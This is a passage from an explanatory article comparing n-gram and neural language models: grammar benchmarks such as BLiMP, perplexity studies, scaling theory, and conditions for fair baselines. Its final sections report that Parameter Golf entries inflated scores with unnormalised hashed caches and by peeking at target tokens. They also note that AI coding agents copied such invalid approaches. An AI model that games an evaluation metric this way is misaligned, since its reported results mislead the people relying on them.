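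Suppose one word in 1,000 depends on a word outside the model's context, and the model gives it a probability of 1/32 when a better model would be almost certain. This adds 5 bits to the loss on that word but only 0.005 bits per word to the average loss, less than a tenth of what Goodman gained by going from 4-grams to 5-grams. A model can therefore get every such word wrong with almost no effect on its perplexity. The entropy of English falls slowly over thousands of characters, probably more because of topics and recurring names than because of nested grammar.

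### Too many parameters for a child

People cannot handle unlimited nesting either, so Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, considered whether an n-gram model might describe a speaker, even if it could not serve as a grammar. They objected that it would need far too many parameters. In an ordinary sentence about people who called to rent a house, the verb "are" comes 15 words after its subject, "people". A model would need 15 words of context to connect the two, and even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁵, or 10⁴⁵, possible contexts of that length.

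Miller and Chomsky then made the task easier. Perhaps a child learns patterns of word categories instead of words, with about four categories possible at each point. That leaves 4¹⁵, or about 10⁹, patterns, but a childhood lasts only about 10⁸ seconds. The child would have to learn ten parameters per second. (The true number is higher, because each context needs a probability for every possible next category.)

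This is a strong objection to a model that learns each context separately. Yang and colleagues cite estimates that a child hears between 6 and 60 million words by age five, too few for each of a billion patterns to appear even once. But a model can share evidence between contexts. Smoothing does this to a limited extent, and a neural network does it by using the same parameters for every context.

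Yang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 50 million words chosen to resemble children's input, after removing sentences that directly illustrated the rules being tested. One test was whether a model preferred "The boy said the girl likes herself" to the same sentence with "himself". On this and a related contrast, a transformer was right 65% of the time and a 5-gram model with Kneser–Ney smoothing 43% (guessing would give 50%). The parameter count thus rules out a table of long contexts as a model of how children learn language, but it does not rule out learning from the statistics of text. The transformers still learned less efficiently than children as the amount of input grew.

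### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Chomsky's most famous objection concerns word sequences that nobody has seen before. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, and English speakers read it aloud with the intonation of a normal sentence. They read the reverse, "furiously sleep ideas green colorless", like a list of unrelated words. Chomsky argued in 1957 that any statistical model would treat the two strings as equally remote from English, because he thought it fair to assume that no pair of words in the sentence had ever occurred together.

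Ordinary smoothing removes the zeros that raw counts give both strings, but it does not solve the problem. If none of the pairs occurred in either order, an interpolated bigram model computes the probability of each word after the first as λ(previous word) × P(word), where λ is the share of probability that goes to the shorter context. Both strings contain the same five words, so most of the factors cancel. Leaving sentence boundaries aside,

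P(original) / P(reverse) = λ(colorless) / λ(furiously)

With Kneser–Ney smoothing, this ratio depends only on how varied the words after "colorless" and "furiously" were in the training text, not on whether either string is grammatical.

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, found a way round this with a bigram model that has hidden word classes. The model uses the previous word x to predict a class c, and the class to predict the next word y:

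P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(y | c)

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose that "colorless" mostly precedes nouns and adjectives in the training text. The model can then learn to associate it with a class that also makes "green" likely, even if "colorless green" never occurs. Nobody has to label the words, because the training procedure, expectation–maximization, alternates between estimating which class linked each pair of words and updating the probabilities to match.

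Pereira used 16 classes and trained the model on newspaper text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, such a model has 1.6 million probabilities to estimate, compared with 2.5 billion for a full bigram table. Pereira's model made the original sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reverse, a difference of 17.6 bits over five words. This result refutes the claim that every statistical model must treat the two strings alike. The objection about nesting remains, because the model still uses only one word of context.

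Sprouse and colleagues (2018), who defend grammatical theory against purely probabilistic accounts, accept Pereira's point that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings. They calculate that even trigram probabilities make the reversed string about 38 times less probable. This is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge, since a single word pair that occurred in the training text, such as "green ideas", could produce the difference. Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005), in *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, found that people who had learned an artificial language could recognise grammatical sequences even when none of the bigrams had occurred in training. Human learners therefore generalise beyond counts of adjacent items, as Chomsky supposed.

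Niu and Penn (2020) write in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling* that Pereira's result opened up a field of research that tests language models' knowledge of syntax much as psychologists test people. One pair of sentences is not enough for such tests. Researchers also cannot simply rank sentences by probability, because an ungrammatical string of common words may be more probable than a grammatical sentence full of rare ones. Instead, they usually compare many pairs of nearly identical sentences.

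### BLiMP

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar. A program generated the pairs from templates written by linguists, using a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one, which differ in one word or in word order. A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The templates tightly control how the two sentences differ, but *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that they often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings.

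The baseline was a 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens. It scored 61.2%, compared with 81.5% for GPT-2, a transformer with 774 million parameters. Individual people agreed with the intended answer 88.6% of the time, and the majority of 20 judges did so for 96.4% of the pairs. The 5-gram model did best on irregular verb forms (79.5%), on which subjects and objects a verb can take (71.9%), and on agreement between words like "this" and their nouns (70.0%). It scored below chance on ellipsis (36.9%), on words such as "ever" that normally need a negation or a question (45.5%), and on the agreement of words like "themselves" (47.9%).

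Results for individual sets are more informative than these averages.

| Acceptable / unacceptable | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tara thinks that *she / herself* sounded like Wayne. | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| David would cure what snake? / What would David cure snake? | 96 | 77 | 91 |
| Rachelle had bought that *chair / chairs*. | 88 | 100 | 96 |
| Tracy praises those lucky *guys / guy*. | 50 | 90 | 96 |
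| Danielle finds out *that / who* many organizations have alarmed Chad. | 83 | 97 | 97 |
| Nina has learned *who / that* most men sound like. | 18 | 56 | 77 |
| Should Monica ever grin? / Monica should ever grin. | 1 | 67 | 98 |

(Percentages of pairs judged correctly. Each example stands for a set of 1,000 pairs.)

### What the 5-gram model can solve

The test sets in the first three rows can be solved from adjacent words alone, because "that herself", "that chairs" and "cure snake" are rare sequences. A neural model's success on these sets is therefore no evidence that it has learned anything beyond local word order.

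An adjective between "those" and its noun lowers the 5-gram model's accuracy by 35 points on average, to about chance. "Those" is still within the model's context, only two words before the noun, but "those lucky guys" is much rarer than "those guys". The model therefore often has to fall back on "lucky guys" or "lucky guy", which leaves out "those", the word that requires a plural noun. Sparse counts can thus keep an n-gram model from learning a rule even when all the relevant words fit in its context.

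The two rows with "that" and "who" show why a high score on one set can mislead. The 5-gram model scores 83% when "that" is correct and 18% when "who" is, as we would expect if it favoured "that" in both cases. Its average over the two sets is about 50%. In the last row, local sequences favour the unacceptable sentence almost every time, so a model has to override them to do well.

The baseline is just as useful for judging weak neural models. When Yang and colleagues trained on only 10 million words, their transformer averaged 63.6% on four areas of grammar, significantly above chance, but the 5-gram model averaged 60.4%. The 5-gram model did better on questions with auxiliary verbs (60.7% against 55.7%) and nearly matched the transformer on "When do you wanna laugh?" versus "Who do you wanna laugh?", a contrast that fits within five words. Without the baseline, the transformer's scores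 on these two tests would look like stronger evidence of grammatical learning than they are.

Such baselines are still used. In *BLiMPPI* (2026), a test of words like "ever" and their counterparts in several languages, 5-gram models averaged 63.2% and scored below chance on Persian.

### Current neural scores

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested seven open-weight models from the Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on the original BLiMP. Scored by sentence probability, they got between 78.4% and 81.9%, about the same as GPT-2. The scoring method explains some of this apparent lack of progress. A version of Gemma 4 trained to follow instructions scored only 59.1% by sentence probability on newly generated pairs with common words, but 89.0% when the researchers asked whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over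 90% on each of the nine contrasts in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) compared published BLiMP results and found that the best transformer matched or beat people in 7 of 11 areas of grammar.

White and Arase also ran a large-scale test similar to Chomsky's. They rebuilt all 67 BLiMP sets with very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives, then checked whether grammatically linked pairs of words, such as a verb and its object, occurred in a large collection of American English. The share of pairs that never occurred there rose from 9.3% in the original sets to 86.3% in the rebuilt ones, but the seven models' average accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 76.0%. Most of the models' grammatical preferences evidently do not depend on having seen those particular words together.

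Adjacent words still influence neural models, though. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the verb "has" must agree with "lieutenant", but "sergeants have" is a natural sequence. Intervening clauses like this one lowered accuracy by a median of 24 points when the words were common, and by 17 when the words were very rare and the misleading sequence was therefore less familiar.

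## How much better do neural models predict the next token?

Cross-entropy measures prediction on every token of an ordinary text, whereas grammar tests compare a few selected sentences. Since the early 2000s, researchers have trained neural and n-gram models on the same text and compared their perplexities on the same test set. The early results are outdated because the networks were tiny by present standards, but several experiments had controls that help explain why neural models predict better.

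### A network with an n-gram model's context

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, started from a weakness of predicting words by counting word sequences. A model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should give a higher probability to "A dog was running in a room". But the sentences share only the word "in", so an n-gram model learns almost nothing about one from the other.

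Their network gives each word a vector of 30 to 100 numbers. To predict the next word, it joins the vectors of the previous n−1 words end to end, passes them through a small hidden layer and applies a softmax. Training adjusts the word vectors together with the rest of the network. Because similar words should end up with similar vectors, training on one sentence also raises the probability of many others like it.

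Like an n-gram model, the network uses a fixed number of previous words, but it needs far fewer parameters than a full table. The largest network, with five words of context and a vocabulary of 17,964, had about 11.9 million parameters, while a full table would need an entry for each of the 3.4 × 10²⁵ possible 6-grams. Each additional word of context adds a fixed number of parameters to the network.

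Bengio and colleagues first used the Brown Corpus, with 800,000 words for training and 181,041 for testing. They merged words that occurred three times or fewer into a single symbol.

| Model | n | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated trigram (Jelinek–Mercer) | 3 | 336 |
| Modified Kneser–Ney, backoff form | 3 | 323 |
| Modified Kneser–Ney, backoff form | 5 | 321 |
| Class-based, 500 word classes | 3 | 312 |
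| Network, 30 numbers per word | 3 | 293 |
| Network, 30 numbers per word | 5 | 279 |
| Network mixed with the interpolated trigram | 5 | 252 |

Bengio and colleagues put the difference between the best network and the best n-gram model at about 24%, because the n-gram model's perplexity of 312 is 24% higher than the network's 252. The network's perplexity is 19% lower than the n-gram model's, a gain of 0.31 bits per word. Part of this gain came from averaging the network's probabilities with those of a trigram model. The unmixed network with the best score on held-out text had a test perplexity of 276, which is 0.18 bits per word better than the class-based model. Mixing always helped, so the network and the trigram model must have made their worst predictions in different places.

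The gain was smaller with more training text. On 14 million words of Associated Press news, the mixed network had a perplexity of 109, compared with 117 for a Kneser–Ney 5-gram, a gain of 0.10 bits. The network might have done better with more training. It had gone through the text only five times, which took three weeks on 40 processors, and showed no sign of overfitting.

Two rows of the table differ only in whether the network used two or four words of context. With two words, the same context as the Kneser–Ney trigram model, the network did 0.14 bits better. Two more words improved the network's prediction by another 0.07 bits, but the Kneser–Ney model's by only 0.01. On this small corpus, about two-thirds of the network's improvement therefore came from making better use of the same two words.

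### Recurrent networks and a shared benchmark

A recurrent network has no fixed limit on context. It processes one word at a time and updates a vector, its state, which can carry information from any earlier word. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues reported in *Recurrent neural network based language model* (2010) that a mixture of several such networks had about 50% lower perplexity than a state-of-the-art backoff model. Halving the perplexity saves one bit per word. The result doesn't show how much a single network gained. In speech recognition, the networks reduced word errors by about 18% on a *Wall Street Journal* task where both kinds of model had the same training text. On a much harder task, where the backoff model had far more training text, the reduction was around 5%.

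Perplexities from different corpora can't be compared. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Mikolov, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) provided a common test with almost a billion words of training text. Its baseline, an unpruned Kneser–Ney 5-gram model, had a perplexity of 67.6. A recurrent network was the best individual model tested. A combination of techniques lowered the baseline's perplexity by 35%, to about 44, a reduction of 0.62 bits per word.

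Later models passed the 5-gram on their own. Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017), in *N-gram Language Modeling Using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design that is better at preserving information over many steps. With one layer it had a perplexity of 48, and with two layers 43. Their Kneser–Ney 5-gram had 68, so the larger network's advantage in bits per word was

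log₂ 68 − log₂ 43 = 6.09 − 5.43 = 0.66

The skipping model in Chelba's earlier list closes more than half of that gap without a recurrent network, with a perplexity of 52.9 on the same benchmark. The benchmark also limits how much any model can gain from a long context, because its sentences are in random order and text from before the current sentence doesn't help. Resetting the recurrent network's state at the start of each sentence barely changed the network's perplexity.

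### Better use of the same words, or more words?

A neural model could predict the next token better than an n-gram model because it generalises between similar words, or because it uses words too far back for the n-gram model to use. In an example from Kong and colleagues, some people go to a bar and meet friends they haven't seen in a long time, and the text breaks off at "and ordered a …". The last few words would also fit "three course menu". "Beer" or "cocktail" becomes much more likely only for a model that can use "bar", 16 words before the gap.

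To separate the two effects, Chelba and colleagues limited LSTMs to the context an n-gram model uses. For each prediction, the network started from a blank state and processed only the last n−1 words. They compared these restricted networks with ordinary LSTMs on the billion-word benchmark and on the Penn Treebank, which has about a million words of training text and a vocabulary of 10,000.

| Model | Penn Treebank | One billion words |
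|---|---|---|
| Kneser–Ney 5-gram | 143 | 68 |
| LSTM with 4 words of context | 106 | 68 |
| LSTM with 8 words of context | 93 | 51 |
| LSTM with 12 words of context | 90 | 46 |
| LSTM with the whole sentence so far | 95 | 43 |

(Test perplexities. No model uses text from earlier sentences. The networks in the last column have two layers.)

On the million-word corpus, the LSTM did 0.43 bits per word better than the Kneser–Ney model with the same four words of context. Extending the context to 12 words gained another 0.24 bits. About two-thirds of the total gain therefore came from better use of the same words, which is close to the proportion in the 2003 experiment. In a variant, the network learned directly from the relative frequencies of the words that followed each context in the training text. With four words of context, its perplexity was 103, compared with 143 for the Kneser–Ney model.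 The Kneser–Ney model used much the same counts, so its higher perplexity was due to how it generalised from them.

When trained on a billion words, the LSTM did not beat the 5-gram until its context was longer than four words. The one-layer version, with a perplexity of 70, was slightly worse than the 5-gram. This makes sense if shared representations mainly compensate for missing data, because a larger corpus contains many more examples of each short context. However, Chelba and colleagues did not tune the restricted networks on this benchmark, and a better network might have had an advantage even with four words of context.

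Even with enough text, shared representations matter as well as context length. Increasing n from 5 to 9 left a Kneser–Ney model's perplexity on the Penn Treebank unchanged at 143. Only 8.6% of the 5-grams in the test text had occurred in training, and only 2% of the 9-grams. Because long contexts almost never recur exactly, a model can learn from the extra words only if it can relate a new context to similar earlier ones, which shared representations make possible.

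Word vectors alone are not enough either. A network like Bengio's, with one hidden layer over a fixed window, had a perplexity of 128 with four words of context, 126 with eight and 127 with 12. It did better than Kneser–Ney smoothing with four words, but the additional words barely helped. The LSTM could combine them more effectively. On the larger corpus, however, its restricted form took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary LSTM, because it had to process each context from the beginning.

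Chelba and colleagues concluded that an LSTM's effective memory is about 9 to 13 words, though that estimate depends on the texts and on networks of that period. Letting the Penn Treebank LSTM carry its state across sentence boundaries lowered perplexity from 95 to 84, so text from before the sentence reduced cross-entropy by 0.18 bits per word. When Scheibner and colleagues tested transformers on whole documents, the models' predictions were still improving as the context reached thousands of characters.

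### Every kind of model on the same stories

In *What's in a Tree*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with modern models and contexts of up to 31 tokens. Their main corpus was TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They trained on 529 million tokens with a vocabulary of 8,192. For each n, they measured the loss on the next token given exactly n−1 tokens of context.

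The study introduces the tree-gram, a model that has a fixed context like an n-gram model but computes its probabilities with a neural network. It turns the tokens into vectors and combines neighbouring ones, partly by multiplying them entry by entry. Each level roughly halves the number of vectors, so with n = 32, five levels are enough to combine the whole context. The model then passes the result back down to the last position, where it predicts the next token. The setting n controls the length of the context, and a separate setting d, the number of entries in each vector, controls how much the model can represent.

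| Model | Result on TinyStories as the context grows |
|---|---|
| Smoothed counts | Level with the tree-gram at small n, then behind; tested up to n = 8 |
| ∞-gram mixed with single-token frequencies | Improves up to n = 4, then gets worse and levels off |
| ∞-gram mixed with a neural model | Levels off by about n = 8 |
| Network with one fixed window | Improves up to n = 16, worse at n = 32 |
| Tree-gram | Improves up to n = 32, level with the deep models until about n = 8 |
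| Deep models (three transformers and Mamba) | Lowest loss at longer contexts |

(Mamba is a recent design that carries a state forward, as a recurrent network does.)

With the shortest contexts, counting n-grams predicts the next token about as well as a neural network does here, as it did on the billion-word benchmark. The network predicts better once exact matches become rare. At n = 8, about 60% of the distinct n-grams in the text occur only once.

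The ∞-gram does much worse here than Liu and colleagues' results might suggest, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Das and colleagues limited it to n−1 tokens of context and gave it half a billion tokens to search, whereas Liu and colleagues used hundreds of billions. In the version without a neural model, Das and colleagues combined it only with single-token frequencies, which ignore the context. A fairer version would mix in shorter n-grams, as Kneser–Ney smoothing does.

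The deep models all reached nearly the same loss at each n. Das and colleagues take this shared value as an estimate of the true n-gram entropy, the lowest average loss possible with that much context. The agreement between quite different designs is good evidence but not proof, because a trained model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy and the designs may share a weakness. The deep models also trained on about six times as many tokens as the tree-grams, counting repeated passes over the text.

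Das and colleagues also trained transformers with the same parameter count, context and number of training steps as each tree-gram. The tree-grams beat the shallow transformers up to about n = 8, but the deeper transformers won at longer contexts. The deeper transformers had to be narrower to keep the parameter count equal, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

At n = 32, the largest tree-gram had a loss of 1.85 nats per token, or 1.81 with a differently shaped tree. A fully trained 12-layer transformer with up to 128 tokens of context had a loss of 1.24. The difference of about 0.8 bits combines the effects of a longer context, more training and a better design. Designs with the same context and number of parameters can differ by even more. The best of three rival models built from products of matrices or larger arrays was 0.19 nats behind the tree-gram at n = 3 and 0.95 nats,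 or 1.4 bits, behind at n = 32.

Das and colleagues repeated the comparison on 130 million tokens of Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) and on 1.05 billion tokens of educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu). The tree-grams were again competitive with the deep models, even without separate tuning for these texts.

The study also includes samples of generated text, like Shannon's approximations to English. With n = 3, a tree-gram produces familiar phrases that don't fit together, such as "came to the war and be friends and her white dress". With n = 32, it continues a story about a girl called Lucy whose new shoe is too big: "She wanted to repair it, but she did not know how." Eleven tokens later, the child asking about the shoe is a boy called Sam. By then the name Lucy is no longer among the 31 tokens the model can use.

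### How much text does a longer context take?

These experiments mostly vary the context and keep the amount of text fixed. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, an earlier study led by Cagnetta, relates context length to the amount of training text. It starts from the idea that more text lets a model use longer contexts, then uses statistics of the text to calculate how fast the loss should fall as the amount of text grows. The theory assumes that the model is large enough and trained long enough that only the amount of text limits its performance.

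In this theory, n is the number of tokens in the context, so a 5-gram model has n = 4. H_n is the uncertainty about the next token when the previous n tokens are known, which in Shannon's notation would be F_{n+1}. The theory assumes that it falls towards the entropy rate H_∞ as a power of n:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The exponent γ measures how quickly text becomes more predictable as context is added. This is the weaker version of Hilberg's conjecture in another form, with γ equal to one minus the conjecture's exponent.

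A second exponent, β, describes how quickly tokens become unrelated as the distance between them grows. (It is not the β of Hilberg's conjecture.) For every pair of token types, one measures how often the second occurs exactly n positions after the first, and subtracts the frequency expected if they were independent. The differences form a square table, C(n), and its largest singular value measures the strongest pattern of association in it. That value also falls roughly as a power of the distance:

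strength of C(n) ∝ n^(−β)

A sample of P tokens gives only an estimate of this table, with random errors proportional to 1/√P. A pattern at distance n stands out from the errors only if n^(−β) is larger than about 1/√P. Solving for n gives the longest distance at which the sample shows any usable relation between tokens:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to H_n with n = n*. Substituting n* into the formula for H_n gives

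loss − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

So the exponent of the learning curve depends only on γ and β, both of which can be measured separately.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, first five points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, first eight points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

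(The measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes 2^(2β), or about 3.4, times as much text. In a table of n-gram counts, adding one token of context multiplies the number of possible entries by 8,192. Loss still falls slowly with more text. Halving its excess over H_∞ takes about 42 times as much text on TinyStories and about 136 times as much on WikiText.

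The predictions agree well with the measured exponents, considering that nothing in the formula was fitted to the learning curves. The measurements behind them are less secure for WikiText than for TinyStories. The central value of γ for WikiText comes from only three points, because the losses at longer contexts had not settled. The correlations in WikiText also follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so its β describes only shorter distances. On TinyStories, the measured exponent falls to 0.149–0.175 when the fit includes 12 points, which barely overlaps the predicted range. The fits also use the loss without subtracting H_∞, so they work only while the loss is well above that limit.

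The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths should fall on top of one another if we multiply each loss by n^γ and divide the amount of text by n^(2β). They approximately did for both collections, except that the curves for a Llama-style transformer on TinyStories matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7 instead of the measured 0.88. All these tests involve contexts of at most a few tens of tokens. Whether the same law holds for models trained on trillions of tokens is an open question.

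### Why counting should learn more slowly

The formula holds only if a model quickly learns to use all the tokens within the distance n*. Transformers seem to do this. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, their losses approached their limits faster than the overall learning curve fell. If a model learns to use these tokens more slowly, its own errors determine the learning curve, and the exponent is smaller than γ/(2β).

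According to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, this should happen to n-gram models and shallow networks. Detecting a relation between tokens 20 positions apart requires only a table of pair counts, which has V² entries for a vocabulary of V tokens. To predict the next token from all 20 preceding tokens, an n-gram model needs counts of 21-grams, and there are V²¹ possible 21-grams. It therefore takes much more text to use the relation than to detect it.

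The usable context of a raw-count table grows only with the logarithm of P, so by the formula for H_n, the excess loss falls as (log P)^(−γ). As a rough estimate, going from a billion to a trillion tokens would reduce the excess by 9% with TinyStories' value of γ, and by 72% under the power law for transformers, if that law held over this range.

The learning curves in the study are for transformers, so the slower rate for n-gram models remains a prediction. The calculation also underestimates good n-gram models, because smoothing shares some evidence between contexts, and common phrases recur far more often than an average over all possible n-grams suggests. But the fixed-window networks of Chelba and colleagues and of Das and colleagues behaved as expected of shallow networks. They stopped improving with longer contexts, while deeper or recurrent models trained on the same text continued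 to improve.

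## What makes a comparison with an n-gram baseline fair?

A neural model can beat a good n-gram model by as little as a few tenths of a bit per token. Differences in training text, vocabulary or scoring can easily change the result by that much, so the comparison means little unless these are the same for both models.

### The same text to learn from and to predict

If the two models train on different text, the difference in their losses reflects the data as well as the design. In Liu and colleagues' tests on text from the Pile, GPT-Neo, which had trained on the Pile, had a loss 0.76 bits per token lower than that of GPT-2, a slightly larger model trained on other text.

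Training an n-gram model and a network on the same text is more practical than matching their size or computation. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers that predict single bytes with transformers that predict pieces of words. The byte models had a lower loss at the same number of parameters, but the word-piece models had a lower loss for the same training computation. An n-gram model has an enormous table but takes little computation to train, so it would be hard to match it to a network on both size and computation.

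The models must also predict the same text. If they divide it into different tokens, the comparison has to be in bits per byte. Wang and colleagues show that dividing a text into tokens doesn't change its total entropy as long as the division is deterministic and reversible.

A tokenizer that discards information about the text makes prediction easier. In Parameter Golf, OpenAI's contest for 16-megabyte language models, one entrant converted all text to lower case, so the model no longer had to predict capitals. According to leon2k2k2k's *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, a history of the contest by a participant, a ruling banned this. A later tokenizer marked capitals with special tokens, turning "The NASA launched." into "TITLE the ALLCAPS nasa launched.", from which a program can recover the original. Predicting capitals added only 0.04 bits per character to the loss of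 Brown and colleagues' trigram model, but even that would be a large advantage in a contest where single techniques rarely gained more than 1%.

The byte count has to be right too. A program that counts 5% too many bytes turns a score of 1.10 into 1.05. Such errors could lead to disqualification under the contest's rules, in *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*.

Unknown words raise a similar problem for word models. Suppose we replace "dog" and "ran", which each occur once in the toy corpus, with a single symbol for rare words. The unigram model's loss on "the dog ran ." drops from 2.79 to 2.29 bits per token because the symbol has twice the probability of either word, but the model is no better at telling the two words apart. If we merged the whole vocabulary into one symbol, the loss would be zero. The models being compared therefore need the same vocabulary, or their losses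 must include the bits needed to spell out unknown words, as the loss of Brown and colleagues' model did.

### The same context and a strong baseline

A transformer has a limited window, so evaluators often cut a test text into blocks. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe the effect on the starting model in Parameter Golf. With separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, the first tokens of each block had almost no context, and the average context was only 512 tokens. Moving the window 64 tokens at a time, with 960 earlier tokens always available as context, lowered the loss by 0.032 bits per byte without any change to the model, but took 16 times as much computation.

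A 5-gram model would gain almost nothing from this change, because only the first four tokens of each block lack a full context. Separate blocks therefore favour the n-gram model. It is also unfair to restart the network at every document while an n-gram cache keeps collecting text from the whole test set.

A fair baseline needs a good smoothing method, because a weak n-gram model makes any network look better by comparison. On the billion-word benchmark, Chelba and colleagues' one-layer LSTM with four words of context lost narrowly to a 5-gram model with Kneser–Ney smoothing, but it would have beaten a 5-gram model with Katz smoothing by almost 0.2 bits per word. Researchers should also choose the n-gram model's order on held-out text, since the best order depends on the smoothing method and the amount of training text.

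Finally, neither model should have trained on the test text. A copy of that text in the training data especially helps an n-gram model with long contexts, so Liu and colleagues removed overlapping documents before testing the ∞-gram.

### Probabilities that sum to 1

The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A program can therefore calculate it without using the probabilities of the other tokens, and you can't tell from the result whether the probabilities sum to 1.

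Stupid backoff doesn't discount seen n-grams, so its scores can sum to more than 1 and aren't proper probabilities. After "dog" in the toy corpus, they sum to 1.333. Dividing each score by this total turns them into probabilities.

| Next token | Score | Loss if we read the score as a probability | Proper probability | Proper loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.415 |
| "the" or "." | 0.1 | 3.322 | 0.075 | 3.737 |
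| cat | 0.067 | 3.907 | 0.05 | 4.322 |
| "ran" or "dog" | 0.033 | 4.907 | 0.025 | 5.322 |

(Losses are in bits. Where a row names two tokens, the figures apply to each.)

If the scores after a context sum to Z, treating them as probabilities understates the loss by log₂ Z bits, whichever token comes next. For a sum of 1.333, the error is 0.415 bits. A model that gave every token a score of 1 would have zero loss on any text.

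A cross-entropy computed from probabilities that sum to more than 1 can fall below the entropy of the source, because the proof that it cannot requires a sum of no more than 1. It also does not correspond to the size of any compressed file, because with a sum of 1.333, an arithmetic coder would have to fit parts with a total length of 1.333 into a range of length 1.

### The n-gram caches of Parameter Golf

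Parameter Golf tested these conditions in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants. Each model and its training code had to fit in a total of 16 MB, and the model had to train in ten minutes on eight H100 graphics processors. On held-out web pages, OpenAI's starting model, a small transformer, scored 1.2244 bits per byte. The best verified score by the deadline was 1.058, and OpenAI later accepted a 1.057 entry submitted on 1 May.

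Many entrants did as Goodman had in 2001 and added an n-gram cache built from the test text that the program had already scored. The cache took up none of the 16 MB because it started empty. This is legitimate, because a decompressor that had recovered the earlier text could build the same cache.

In late March, the reported losses became extraordinarily low. shinegami-2002 (2026), in *0.8128 BPB*, reported that a cache had lowered the loss from 1.1218 to 0.8128 bits per byte. RoyiRa (2026), in *Record*, reported 0.1003 with a cache and several other additions, down from 1.1271 before them. A list of the contest's *Pull requests* from 27 March includes a claim of 0.00000035, a loss at which a million bytes of web text would compress to about a third of a bit.

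### How hashing inflated the scores

These caches used hashing to save memory. The program calculated a slot number from each n-gram's tokens and added 1 to the count in that slot, without storing the n-gram itself. Each table had a fixed number of slots, about four million in several entries, so unrelated n-grams could share one. One table counted contexts, and another counted contexts together with the next token. The program then divided the second count by the first, usually only for the token that actually came next.

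Suppose the slot for a context holds a count of 10 and, because of shared slots, each of the 1,024 possible next tokens has a count of 5. The program then gives each token a probability of 5/10. These scores sum to 512 instead of 1, so the loss is understated by 9 bits. A proper estimate would divide 5 by the sum of the tokens' counts, 5,120, and give each token a probability of about 0.001.

One entry shows the size of the effect. Idan3011 (2026) first claimed a score of 0.2722 in *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU*. A revised version looked up the counts of all 1,024 tokens and scored 0.3922. Idan3011 described its probabilities as normalised, but the program still divided by the separate context count. In *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, AnirudhRahul (2026) replaced that count with the sum of all tokens' counts. The score became 1.5134, worse than the 1.1474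 of the network alone. Idan3011 closed the entry the same day, 27 March, and attributed the earlier n-gram gains to collisions and the wrong denominator.

The corrected score also shows how little useful information the table held. The program gave the cache a fixed weight of one half, so a completely useless cache would have added exactly one bit per token to the score. The actual cache added 0.37 bits per byte, or about 0.9 bits per token. This is evidence against a crowded hash table with a fixed weight, but it is little evidence against n-gram caches in general.

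### What the organisers ruled out

According to a volunteer who reviewed shinegami-2002's submission, an organiser disallowed hashed n-gram caches on 27 March in a ruling on another entry. The volunteer found the same fault in ten entries, including shinegami-2002's, and recommended closing that submission. The organiser rejected RoyiRa's entry, saying that hashed caches did not renormalise the probabilities correctly and used the target token to decide how to mix them.

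The target token is the one the model is supposed to predict. A program that looks at it can, for example, use the cache only when the cache favours the right answer. In a subtler case from leon2k2k2k's history, a program raised the probabilities of tokens suggested by recent text, but two of its three components checked whether the target continued a word before deciding whether to act. A corrected version kept only the third component, which used sequences of 16 tokens and remained in the 1.057 model.

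*Return to the Competition*, by a participant whose 0.9642 entry was affected, calls the decision a retroactive ban on n-gram caching. The ban seems to have been narrower, since the corrected component survived. During the contest, participants also agreed on four written conditions. A prediction may depend only on earlier tokens, its probabilities must sum to 1, a program must score text before learning from it, and it may score each token only once.

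The faults spread quickly because most entrants used AI coding agents. OpenAI writes that when an invalid entry got an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied its approach.

### Dividing a token among its bytes

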